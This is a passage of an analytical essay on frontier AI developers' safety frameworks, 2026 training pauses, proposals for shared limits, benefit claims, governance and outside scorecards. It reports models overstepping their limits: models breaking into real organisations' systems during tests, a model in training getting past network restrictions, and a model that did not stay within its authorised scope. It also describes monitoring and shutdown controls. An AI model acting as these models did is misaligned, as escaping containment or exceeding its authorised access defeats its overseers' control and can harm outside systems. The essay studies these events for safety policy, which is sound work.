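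The public announcement is valuable because it would stop OpenAI from lowering its standard quietly. But checking that an adjustment adds little overall risk is a marginal test, and every release in the example above would pass such a test. It is also easy to be more careful than a rival that is very careless. OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's rewrite in that it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model. But its approval rule is looser, because OpenAI's management has the final say, while Anthropic needs its board and trust to approve a decision that relies heavily on this reasoning.

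### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026. After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that could run code or use tools with internet access. It later restored a more restricted way to run code and assessed tasks individually before letting them resume. By mid-August it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the largest run restarted on August 28.

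OpenAI described these changes as part of a wider tightening for more capable models, not only a response to the breach, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Some of the burden is permanent, since the company estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the models it covers.

Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests. The company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It announced this on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

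In September, after a model in training got past network restrictions, OpenAI stopped again, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

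On September 28 OpenAI proposed a rule that might have made such stops less improvised. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities can emerge at each level and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The proposal would move the safety argument much earlier, to cover models still inside the company, like those that breached Hugging Face.

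By November 18, OpenAI had organised its safeguards around three stages, with safety reviews between them. During research, it keeps models in isolated environments without live internet access. A system called Control Room can stop further output from a research task within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers running the task have not built their own shutdown. Once employees start using a model, it may gain access to the internet, internal messages and code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment tests and close monitoring. At public release, OpenAI adds further protection against misuse. It accepts that the safety cases slow its releases.

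Anthropic's latest delay is longer. It has put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is using the time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to this work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

The frameworks required only some of these steps. The next table compares each step with the published rules. The companies have not sorted the steps this way.

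| Step | Did the company's framework require it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's stricter controls on Astra in August | Largely. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, though OpenAI acted before it had settled on that rating |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause and hold on its largest run | In part. The framework calls for safeguards but sets no pause of this length or breadth |
| Anthropic's halted evaluations and training environments | No. Its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and its leaders chose to stop |
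| OpenAI's 11-day halt in September | No. The cause was a failure of containment, not a new level of ability |
| OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | In part. The framework bars release until the risk is low enough, but it has no threshold for models that exceed their authorised scope |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Apparently not. Amodei presented it as a voluntary step |

Forecasts of dangerous ability therefore explain only part of what happened. Much of the rest was due to accidents and the judgement of a few leaders. The companies deserve credit for stopping when no rule forced them to, but the same leaders could have continued without breaking a promise.

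The pauses also bear on the collective action argument. Both companies stopped without any agreement that their rivals would do the same, which shows that a short unilateral pause is possible. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Amodei calls six weeks substantial when US rivals are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Pausing alone would be much harder if a safety problem took a year to solve.

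### Proposals for shared limits

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that AI might advance faster than researchers' ability to understand and control it. He proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier.

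Amodei's follow-up on November 30 proposed turning this into law. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or beginning to use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test models, and regulators could block a release, internal use or training if they found the risk unacceptable. This would give the final decision to someone who doesn't profit from going ahead. The proposal also comes much closer to what Williams and Freund said in March that Anthropic's own logic required.

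OpenAI published its statement a few hours later. Altman and Brockman call for limits on superintelligence, arguing that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people's abilities grow. They also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. Like Anthropic in February, they worry that caution puts a company at a disadvantage, but they use this to argue for common standards.

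Developers need a common measure to apply a shared limit, and OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n words or parts of words that come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gives each correct word a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If the probability rises to 1 in 2, the perplexity falls to 2. Developers can calculate perplexity for almost any language model, and it stays useful for longer than an exam, which can't distinguish between models once they all get full marks.

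This perplexity measure has serious weaknesses as a legal or industry limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its systems became much more capable. OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but it calculated the figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A perplexity score also doesn't show how far a model exceeds a person, which is what OpenAI wants to limit.

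OpenAI would focus the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the model, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved. This tests control more directly than perplexity does, and a model could fail it without having caused any harm. But the statement does not specify the threshold's value, who would enforce it, or what role governments would play. OpenAI has separately called for mandatory national rules based on capability. Until Congress acts, it supports state bills, including California proposals on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, and wants to develop voluntary standards with other companies.

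The first of the voluntary steps has already proved hard to carry out as promised. In September Altman said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. In November the company announced that staff from four organisations would become embedded assessors. Critics told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

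## The claim that everyone will benefit

Proposals for shared limits assume that advanced AI is worth building if people can keep it under control. The companies defend that assumption by promising broad benefits, and those benefits also have to justify any risk that remains after testing and safeguards.

### The goals in the companies' words

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, "benefits all of humanity". Its 2018 Charter, which is still on its website, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five principles for pursuing the mission: resisting the concentration of power (democratisation), helping people achieve their own goals (empowerment), aiming for an excellent life for everyone (universal prosperity), working with others on new risks (resilience),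 and changing OpenAI's positions as it learns (adaptability).

OpenAI used to mention safety more prominently. Gioino (2026) reports that the company removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit company. Euronews (2026) compared the new principles with the Charter and found more emphasis on society adapting to each new level of AI. Safety is still one of OpenAI's aims, since Altman writes that the company must make safe systems. But OpenAI repeats the short mission statement in its legal framework and policy proposals, and that statement now covers only who should benefit.

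Meta wants to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, so that people can direct it towards what they value in their own lives. Google DeepMind describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Anthropic has a more modest aim, and says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it wants the benefits of its models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large".

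Anthropic's aim is the only one of the four with a clear condition for failure, which is that the harms outweigh the benefits. Failure to benefit all of humanity is much harder to define. Leaving one person worse off would count as failure on a strict reading, but almost any popular product would succeed on a loose one.

### A large gain, a shared gain and a say

A promise of broad benefit could mean a large total gain, a gain that reaches most people, or a say for people in how the technology is used. Suppose AI adds $10 trillion a year to the world's income. If that money is shared equally among 8 billion people, each gets $1,250, but if the same total goes to the richest 1 per cent, each of them gets $125,000. Even with equal shares, a handful of executives might have decided which systems to build and how much danger to accept.

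Anthropic's test is based on total gains and losses, so a model could pass it while making many people poorer, as long as others gained more. Elsewhere, Anthropic warns that a few companies or countries could lock in advantages that leave others behind, but its policy has no separate test for how widely the gains are spread.

OpenAI promises all three. As evidence that its products reach ordinary people, OpenAI (2026) points out in its June policy agenda that ChatGPT is available free, that as many women as men use its tools, and that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it. The income figure is weak evidence, because the great majority of the world's workers earn less than $100,000. Free access also doesn't give people a share of the wealth, so it wouldn't replace the income of an accountant who lost her job to an AI system.

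Altman accepts that access alone may not be enough and says governments may need to consider new economic models. OpenAI's policy agenda mentions public wealth funds, tax reform and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. Only governments could enact most of these, so OpenAI is promising an outcome it can't deliver by itself. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state, shared by 64 per cent of respondents overall.

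Meta offers people a say over their own use of AI. This is valuable, but it gives them no influence over whether Meta trains a more dangerous model next year. Altman writes that democratic processes, and not just AI companies, should settle the key decisions about AI. He doesn't explain which decisions he means or how OpenAI would hand them over. The Decoder's reporter notes in *Sam Altman outlines five principles* that Altman contrasts a few companies controlling superintelligence with people having access to it, and leaves out a market with many competing providers. Altman and Brockman did defend competition seven months later, in their November statement.

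### Why build something dangerous?

Anthropic and OpenAI both expect their systems to become dangerous, and they defend building them in much the same way. They argue that the gains will be very large and that someone will build such systems anyway. They also argue that a careful developer at the frontier lowers the overall danger through its research, example and influence on policy, and that commercial success pays for this work.

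Some evidence already points to gains in science and security. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic says that more than 10,000 scientists had used its research connectors in the previous 28 days. These connectors link Claude to scientific tools and literature. Anthropic also says that its Mythos Preview model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, browsers and other software, which the owners can fix if they learn of them before attackers do. Many Americans hope for much larger gains, with 48 per cent in Anthropic's survey ranking curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI.

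The number of scientists who use a tool shows that they find it worth trying, but not how many treatments will result. A more serious objection is that the companies have to justify building these systems now. If two more years of safety work would delay a cure from 2030 to 2032, the deaths in those two years that the cure would have prevented would be a terrible loss. But far more people would die if the cure were never found. People who argue for speed often count the total gain from AI, though going faster adds only a fraction of it.

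Altman replies that society has to experience each level of AI to learn how to handle it. He gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI was nervous about releasing. He now considers the worry misplaced, but says it led the company to discover "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems in stages and learning from each one. This is a good argument for releasing AI in stages, but it doesn't show how quickly one stage should follow another.

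### Would someone else build it?

The close race between the leading developers is the best evidence for this premise. If one stopped, the others would probably continue, at least for a while.

However, this premise undermines the first one. If a rival would build a similar system a few months later, most of the same cures would also arrive a few months later. A company that excuses the danger because it would have come anyway can't also claim full credit for the benefits. It can claim credit only for bringing them a few months sooner and for whatever it does better than the rival would have. Most of the argument then depends on whether a careful developer makes AI safer.

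A company that cites the AI race as its reason for working at the frontier may also speed up that race. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes several ways this happens. Other developers copy Anthropic's models by training on their answers, use Claude in their own AI research, and pick up ideas that spread from Anthropic's laboratories. Anthropic's success also attracts investment by showing what is possible and profitable. thezvi adds that companies push harder when they fall behind, and thinks this is having a large effect on OpenAI.

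In February, Anthropic called these effects a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its finding that risks were low, and promised to keep assessing them. Some of them would be hard to avoid, since even a very cautious company can't stop competitors from learning that a product is popular. But these effects may be the largest harm from Anthropic's existence, so a test that weighs benefits against harms and leaves them unresolved can't settle whether the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier.

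In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. This would typically apply if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. The promise would be hard to enforce because OpenAI decides which rivals share its values. Altman's 2026 principles contain only a softer version, in which he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

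### Does a careful developer make AI safer?

Anthropic describes two main ways it lowers the overall danger. One is to make safety practices cheap enough for a competitive company to use. It argues that this takes repeated trial and error inside such a company, because outsiders would only be theorising about what is practical. This helps mainly if other developers adopt the practices or governments require them. The other way is to inform the public and policymakers about what AI systems can do. Anthropic thinks this can help even if no competitor follows its example, because people take a leading developer's warnings more seriously.

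OpenAI made a similar argument in its Charter. It wrote that it must be at the cutting edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to address AGI's effects on society.

There is some evidence for each part of this premise:

- **Research.** Other papers cited Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, more than 1,000 times in 2025.
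- **Example.** Anthropic was the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, and eleven others had done so by the end of 2025.
- **Policy.** Anthropic supported California's Senate Bill 53, which became law. Anthropic (2026) later proposed that governments require testing, outside evaluators and disclosure of incidents, and that they invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out.

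OpenAI also supports the California and New York laws and a bill in Illinois. It wants Congress to require a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most capable models. Once a comprehensive federal law is in place, OpenAI wants it to replace state laws on the same risks. That would make AI safer only if the federal law were at least as demanding as the state laws it replaced.

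Some of this good work doesn't require a company to build frontier models. METR, which doesn't build them, came up with the idea behind the frameworks. Many outside researchers also study Claude, and Anthropic estimates that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers are looking for serious misalignment in its released models at any time. These researchers need someone to build frontier models, but if another company would do so anyway, it doesn't have to be Anthropic. Anthropic's strongest contribution is probably finding out what it is like to run a company under a framework, which METR couldn't do by proposing one.

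The premise also depends on the company being careful, and its record is mixed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

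Anthropic was also slow to notice that its models had broken into real organisations during tests. The office of US Representative Casar points out in a letter to the company that the first incident occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records only on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office concludes that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

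Anthropic can fairly reply that people know about these failures because it disclosed them, and that such openness is one of the benefits it claims to bring. But being open about accidents doesn't mean having fewer of them. thezvi praises Anthropic for sharing such failures, while noting how long they lasted and how many people they involved.

The fair comparison is between Anthropic and the developer that would take its place, not a company that never makes mistakes. Anthropic might be careless by the standards of a nuclear plant and still be much more careful than its replacement. But its place at the frontier is justified only if that extra care outweighs any speed Anthropic adds to the AI race. Nobody has measured either quantity well enough to compare them.

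### Who pays, and what the money changes

Frontier AI is expensive, so a company that wants to do safety research on the best models needs either customers or very patient backers. Anthropic uses some of its commercial success for public purposes. It gives nonprofits discounts of 70 to 75 per cent on its Team and Enterprise plans, and some socially valuable users get the same support as its highest-paying customers. Altman similarly says that OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power, despite relatively small revenue, because it believes in universal prosperity, which requires much cheaper AI.

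The same purchases would make sense for a company that only wanted to dominate the market. The Decoder observes that all five principles also serve as a rationale for some of OpenAI's more unusual business moves. The principles could still be sincere, but we can't tell from OpenAI building data centres and signing up users whether it is following its mission or its commercial interest. That would take a decision in which the two conflict, such as giving up a profitable product because it would do more harm than good.

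Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", which is one reason it publishes safety goals. In February it also wrote that it doesn't aim to keep its position at the frontier regardless of the consequences, but it gave no example of a consequence that would be too serious. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a company can still put safety first for one product, but giving up a place at the frontier would be much harder.

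### How benefits enter the decision

Anthropic has to say in every Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks, but in February it listed the benefits without estimating them. It grouped them under especially beneficial uses of AI, practical safety measures and informing the world, and gave examples of each. Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed a "societal cost-benefit test", but its final determination was two sentences long and gave no figure for benefits or risks.

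Anthropic relied on an unusual benefit, arguing that continuing to develop and release models keeps the company in a position to do good. It didn't argue that Claude's help for scientists and programmers outweighed the danger. Much of the good it had in mind is making AI less dangerous, through better safety methods, warnings and advice on regulation. So Anthropic was mostly weighing the risk it creates against the risk it hopes to remove. This fits the wider argument, because if someone else would build similar models anyway, Anthropic can't claim much credit for what its models do for their users. But it also makes the determination depend almost entirely on the unproven claim that a careful developer lowers the total danger.

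Anthropic said in February that the benefits section might become "more load-bearing" if risks rose. Its estimate of misalignment risk has since risen, though according to Webull's report on the August document, Anthropic still considered the test passed. The company now says it has met its threshold for automated research, so its next determination will need a much stronger account of the benefits than the February list.

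Companies can roughly estimate at least some of the risks. In the August report, as thezvi describes it, Anthropic estimated how likely a well-resourced group was to develop and use a new biological weapon. It put the chance that any one such group makes a serious attempt at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. It treated a total chance of 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate, and its other estimates were as low as 1 in 20,000. Both totals match the separate estimates if there are ten such groups. thezvi thinks even the high figure is too low.

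Anthropic also noted that a 1 per cent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. As a rough illustration, if that figure is $200 billion and a new weapon would do ten times as much damage as COVID-19, the expected damage would be $400 billion a year at the high end of Anthropic's range, where the yearly chance is 0.2 per cent, and $1 billion at the low end. Claude would be responsible for only part of this, and nobody knows how much. If a company's models were worth $20 billion a year to the world and accounted for a tenth of the danger, they would easily pass the test at the low end, where their share of the expected damage would be $100 million, but fail it at the high end, where their share would be $40 billion.

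Figures this uncertain can't decide whether to release a model, but they show readers which assumptions matter, and a list of good works doesn't.

OpenAI, by contrast, begins its legal framework with its mission and the significant benefits it expects from AI, but leaves benefits out when it describes how it decides whether to accept a risk. It considers how likely and how large the harm is, whether its safeguards are sufficient, and what margin of safety to allow. The disadvantage of leaving benefits out is that OpenAI never has to explain publicly why the remaining risk is worth taking.

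Meta's 2025 framework combined the two approaches. Benefits could count in favour of a model below its critical threshold, but no benefit could justify releasing one above it. In version 2, Meta's staff outline a model's expected benefits, abilities and intended uses at the start of the process, but the rules for each risk level refer only to risk. A High or Critical model must have safeguards that reduce its risk to "moderate or lower" before release. For models already at that level, Meta says it may consider other factors in its final decision, which could include benefits. This order makes sense because a company that weighs benefits only after making a model acceptably safe is less likely to use them to justify a catastrophic risk.

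### A small chance of losing everything

Weighing benefits against harms works much less well when the possible loss is total and permanent. It works reasonably well for ordinary products, such as a new drug that may help a million patients and harm a thousand, because doctors can stop prescribing the drug if the harm turns out to be worse than expected.

The numbers in the following table are invented. Suppose an AI system saves a million lives a year through better medicine, but also creates a small chance each year of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people.

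| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Lives saved minus expected deaths | Chance of catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 920,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | −7 million | 9.5% |

The system passes a simple cost-benefit test in the first two rows and fails it badly in the third. It passes only if the chance of harm is below about 1 in 8,000. No test today could tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000, so the company would be guessing whether the system passes.

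Experience wouldn't help much, because a few years without a rare catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. The system would look like an obvious success even if it belonged in the third row. Iterative deployment has the same weakness, because people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. It is sensible for scams, bad advice and even serious cyberattacks, but it offers much less protection against a first failure that nobody can reverse, unless smaller failures give a warning.

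The table also leaves out everyone who might live later. If the catastrophe prevented another 80 billion people from being born, and their lives counted equally, the system would have to be 11 times as safe to pass. People disagree about whether to count possible future lives this way, but the companies can recognize that the harm of extinction goes beyond the number of deaths without settling that question.

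Passing the test doesn't settle when to release a system either. Suppose the system belongs in the second row, and a two-year delay would let engineers move it to the first. During the delay, 400,000 lives would be lost, because the system would have saved a net 200,000 in each of those years. After that, the safer system would save 720,000 more lives a year than the original, making up for the loss in about seven months. If the delay made the system no safer, or if a careless rival took over in the meantime, the 400,000 lives would be lost without any benefit. People who want to go faster and people who want to slow down therefore disagree largely about what a delay would achieve, and much less about whether AI will do good.

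### Who may accept the risk for others

Nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that affects the whole world the way a patient can refuse an operation after weighing its risks. Most of the people at risk from a pandemic or an uncontrolled AI system would not have agreed to any terms, unlike a company's customers, who accept its terms when they sign up.

One defence is that people would have good reason to agree if asked. In the second row of the table, a person chosen at random has a 1 in 8,000 chance each year that the system saves their life and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it kills them, so the system is a good bet for that person. But this holds only if the benefits reach everyone. If all the lives saved are among the richest billion people, each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being saved, while the other 7 billion people get only the risk. The system saves the same number of lives, but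 most of humanity would have good reason to refuse. A company that wants to rely on this kind of agreement has to show that its benefits are widely shared as well as large.

Some people would object even if everyone came out ahead on average. They might think no private group has the right to risk other people's lives without permission, however good the odds. On this view, the company needs authority from a process that the people at risk can influence. For example, elected governments set up regulators to decide how safe an aircraft must be.

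The companies partly accept this. Altman wants democratic processes to settle key decisions, and Anthropic writes that outside bodies should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. Amodei's November proposal would let regulators block a model. Until such a proposal becomes law, the companies' executives decide. Altman writes that OpenAI may one day have to give people less freedom in using AI to make society more resilient. He promises to be open about such changes, but openness alone would not give people a vote on them.

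Companies could also ask the public directly. Anthropic's survey is a small step in that direction, and the company can learn from it what people hope for and fear. But it covers only the United States, which has less than 5 per cent of the world's people, and people who hope for a cancer cure haven't necessarily consented to a particular level of danger.

Waiting for permission to develop AI also needs a justification, because people who would benefit from AI have not agreed to go without it. A person with a fatal illness, for example, may reasonably object to a delay that others impose. But this doesn't make companies the right judges of whether to wait, since they profit only from going ahead.

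### The bodies meant to protect the mission

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations incorporated in Delaware, where the directors of such companies must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Directors of ordinary companies have less freedom to put the public first. But the law gives the public little power, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. OpenAI's Charter describes a stronger duty, saying that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

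Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose most important power is to appoint some of the company's directors. In 2025, for example, the trust appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, to the board. That appointment was uncontested, so it gives little idea of what the trust would do if it disagreed with the chief executive about a dangerous model.

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trust mostly receives information and gives advice. Anthropic briefs it regularly, shares the unredacted version of its safety goals, and consults it before the board approves changes to the policy. The trust votes only on Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, not on ordinary Risk Reports or releases.

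In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses. These powers are useful because executives might otherwise pick friendly reviewers or avoid a review altogether. According to thezvi's account of the August report, the trust had not yet asked for a review. It may have seen no need, since METR (2026) had already reviewed part of the February report.

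When OpenAI restructured in 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation received the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Altman says OpenAI will make significant use of the foundation's resources to help society cope with new risks. The foundation could therefore serve OpenAI's mission by paying for charitable work and by replacing directors who neglect that mission. Replacing directors matters more if the company goes wrong, and it is harder when the board includes investors who, Gioino reports, directly receive a share of OpenAI's profits.

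OpenAI's earlier structure was tested in November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that then controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and within five days he was back as chief executive under a mostly new board. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they needed employees and investors to accept the decision. Those groups had a great deal of money at stake in the company's success, and the people the mission is supposed to benefit had no part in the dispute.

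## What outside assessments have found

Outsiders have assessed the frameworks mainly by reading them. They know a good deal about whether the documents are complete, but they have only scattered evidence about whether companies follow them and almost no direct evidence about whether following them reduces harm.

### What the policies contain

The simplest assessment is METR's comparison of twelve policies, which records which of nine elements each policy includes. Every policy except Naver's covers the security of model weights. Nine policies give conditions for halting a release and eight give conditions for halting development, but only six give both. Naver, Amazon and xAI give conditions only for halting a release, Magic and NVIDIA give them only for halting development, and Cohere gives neither.

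SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* tries to measure how strong each promise is, which an inventory like this can't show. It scores the same twelve companies on 65 criteria. On each criterion, a company gets 0 per cent if its framework doesn't mention the practice and 100 per cent if it meets the highest standard. A commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency. SaferAI published its reasons for each score.

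The next table compares the two assessments on three elements.

| Element | Policies that include it, according to METR | SaferAI's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for halting development | 8: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, NVIDIA | Four companies at 50%, the other eight at 25% or below |
| Bringing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, five companies at 0% |
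| When and how often to test | 9: the seven above, plus Magic and Naver | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90%, seven companies at 10% or below |

SaferAI scored only five companies above 10 per cent for how often they test, so at least four of the nine that METR counted must have scored 10 per cent or less. A company could make METR's list by saying that it tests before release, but SaferAI wanted a regular schedule. The two also disagree about xAI. SaferAI gave it one of the four top scores for halting development, based on a heavily hedged statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", while METR did not count xAI at all.

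### How the twelve frameworks scored

SaferAI gave equal weight to four parts of risk management. Identification covers finding risks and working out how they could cause harm. Analysis covers setting an acceptable level of risk and matching thresholds. Treatment covers safeguards and testing, and governance covers who is responsible for decisions and oversight.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
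|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
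| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copies the best-scoring framework on each criterion. It would score three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where AI companies could follow the example of banks, airlines and nuclear operators, which have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. In analysis, even the imaginary company reaches only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods for AI.

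These scores are for the frameworks as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite and Meta's second version. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. An organisation that grades a document it helped write is likely to find its own ideas in it, though that doesn't make G42's score wrong.

### Anticipation compared with testing and reporting

Judging by the medians, companies seem only slightly worse at anticipating risks than at dealing with them. The gap is larger on individual criteria, at least among the leaders.

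| What SaferAI looked for | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A process for finding unknown kinds of risk before release | 0% | 10% |
| Modelling how risks could lead to harm | 4% | 41% (Meta) |
| Rigorous testing of abilities | 0% | 64% (Anthropic) |
| Sharing test results | 0% | 77% (Anthropic) |
| Clear rules for deciding whether to proceed | 10% | 75% (six companies) |
| Measures against loss of control | 0% | 30% (OpenAI) |

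The best companies have fairly detailed plans for testing and reporting. None of the twelve companies has more than a hint of a plan for finding new kinds of danger before release, and nine scored zero on this. The median scores are so close because the weaker companies do badly on almost everything.

At least one company's search for unknown risks has also weakened. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI set up a dedicated workstream to add new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. SaferAI gave the 2025 edition almost no credit on this point. Meta scores better for its work after release, with 50 per cent for its process for identifying new risks and 75 per cent for feeding them back into its threat models.

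Companies are weak at anticipating dangers, and also at planning how to deal with those they foresee. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent, because the companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Each expert could decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

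The table gives the latest scores, overall and for four of the six areas, alongside overall scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). "Existential safety" means readiness for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
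| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

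The three leaders again did best at sharing information and worst at preparing for systems that don't exist yet. The index doesn't grade risk identification or modelling separately, so it can't directly confirm SaferAI's finding. But one reviewer complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and said companies don't discuss how they choose which risks to test for.

The two assessments aren't fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for safety frameworks, though the institute's own panel did the grading. They still ranked companies differently. SaferAI put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit promises about modelling risks and monitoring models after release. The institute, which also considered research and other practices, put Google DeepMind well ahead.

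Every company graded in both editions scored lower in 2026 except Meta. Most of the changes among the highest-scoring companies are too small to mean much, particularly since the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators. Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- even though the company had just dropped its promise to pause. One reviewer said that dropping the promise had undermined frameworks across the industry, but the panel praised the framework's detailed definitions, named responsible officer and outside reviews. A single grade may not show that a framework has become more informative but less binding.

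### Objections to the scoring

The companies and their industry body have made general arguments about frameworks, some of which would be reasons to doubt these scores. The most important is that AI developers lack the long accident records behind safety rules in aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI took its criteria from those industries, so a low score might only show that the field is young.

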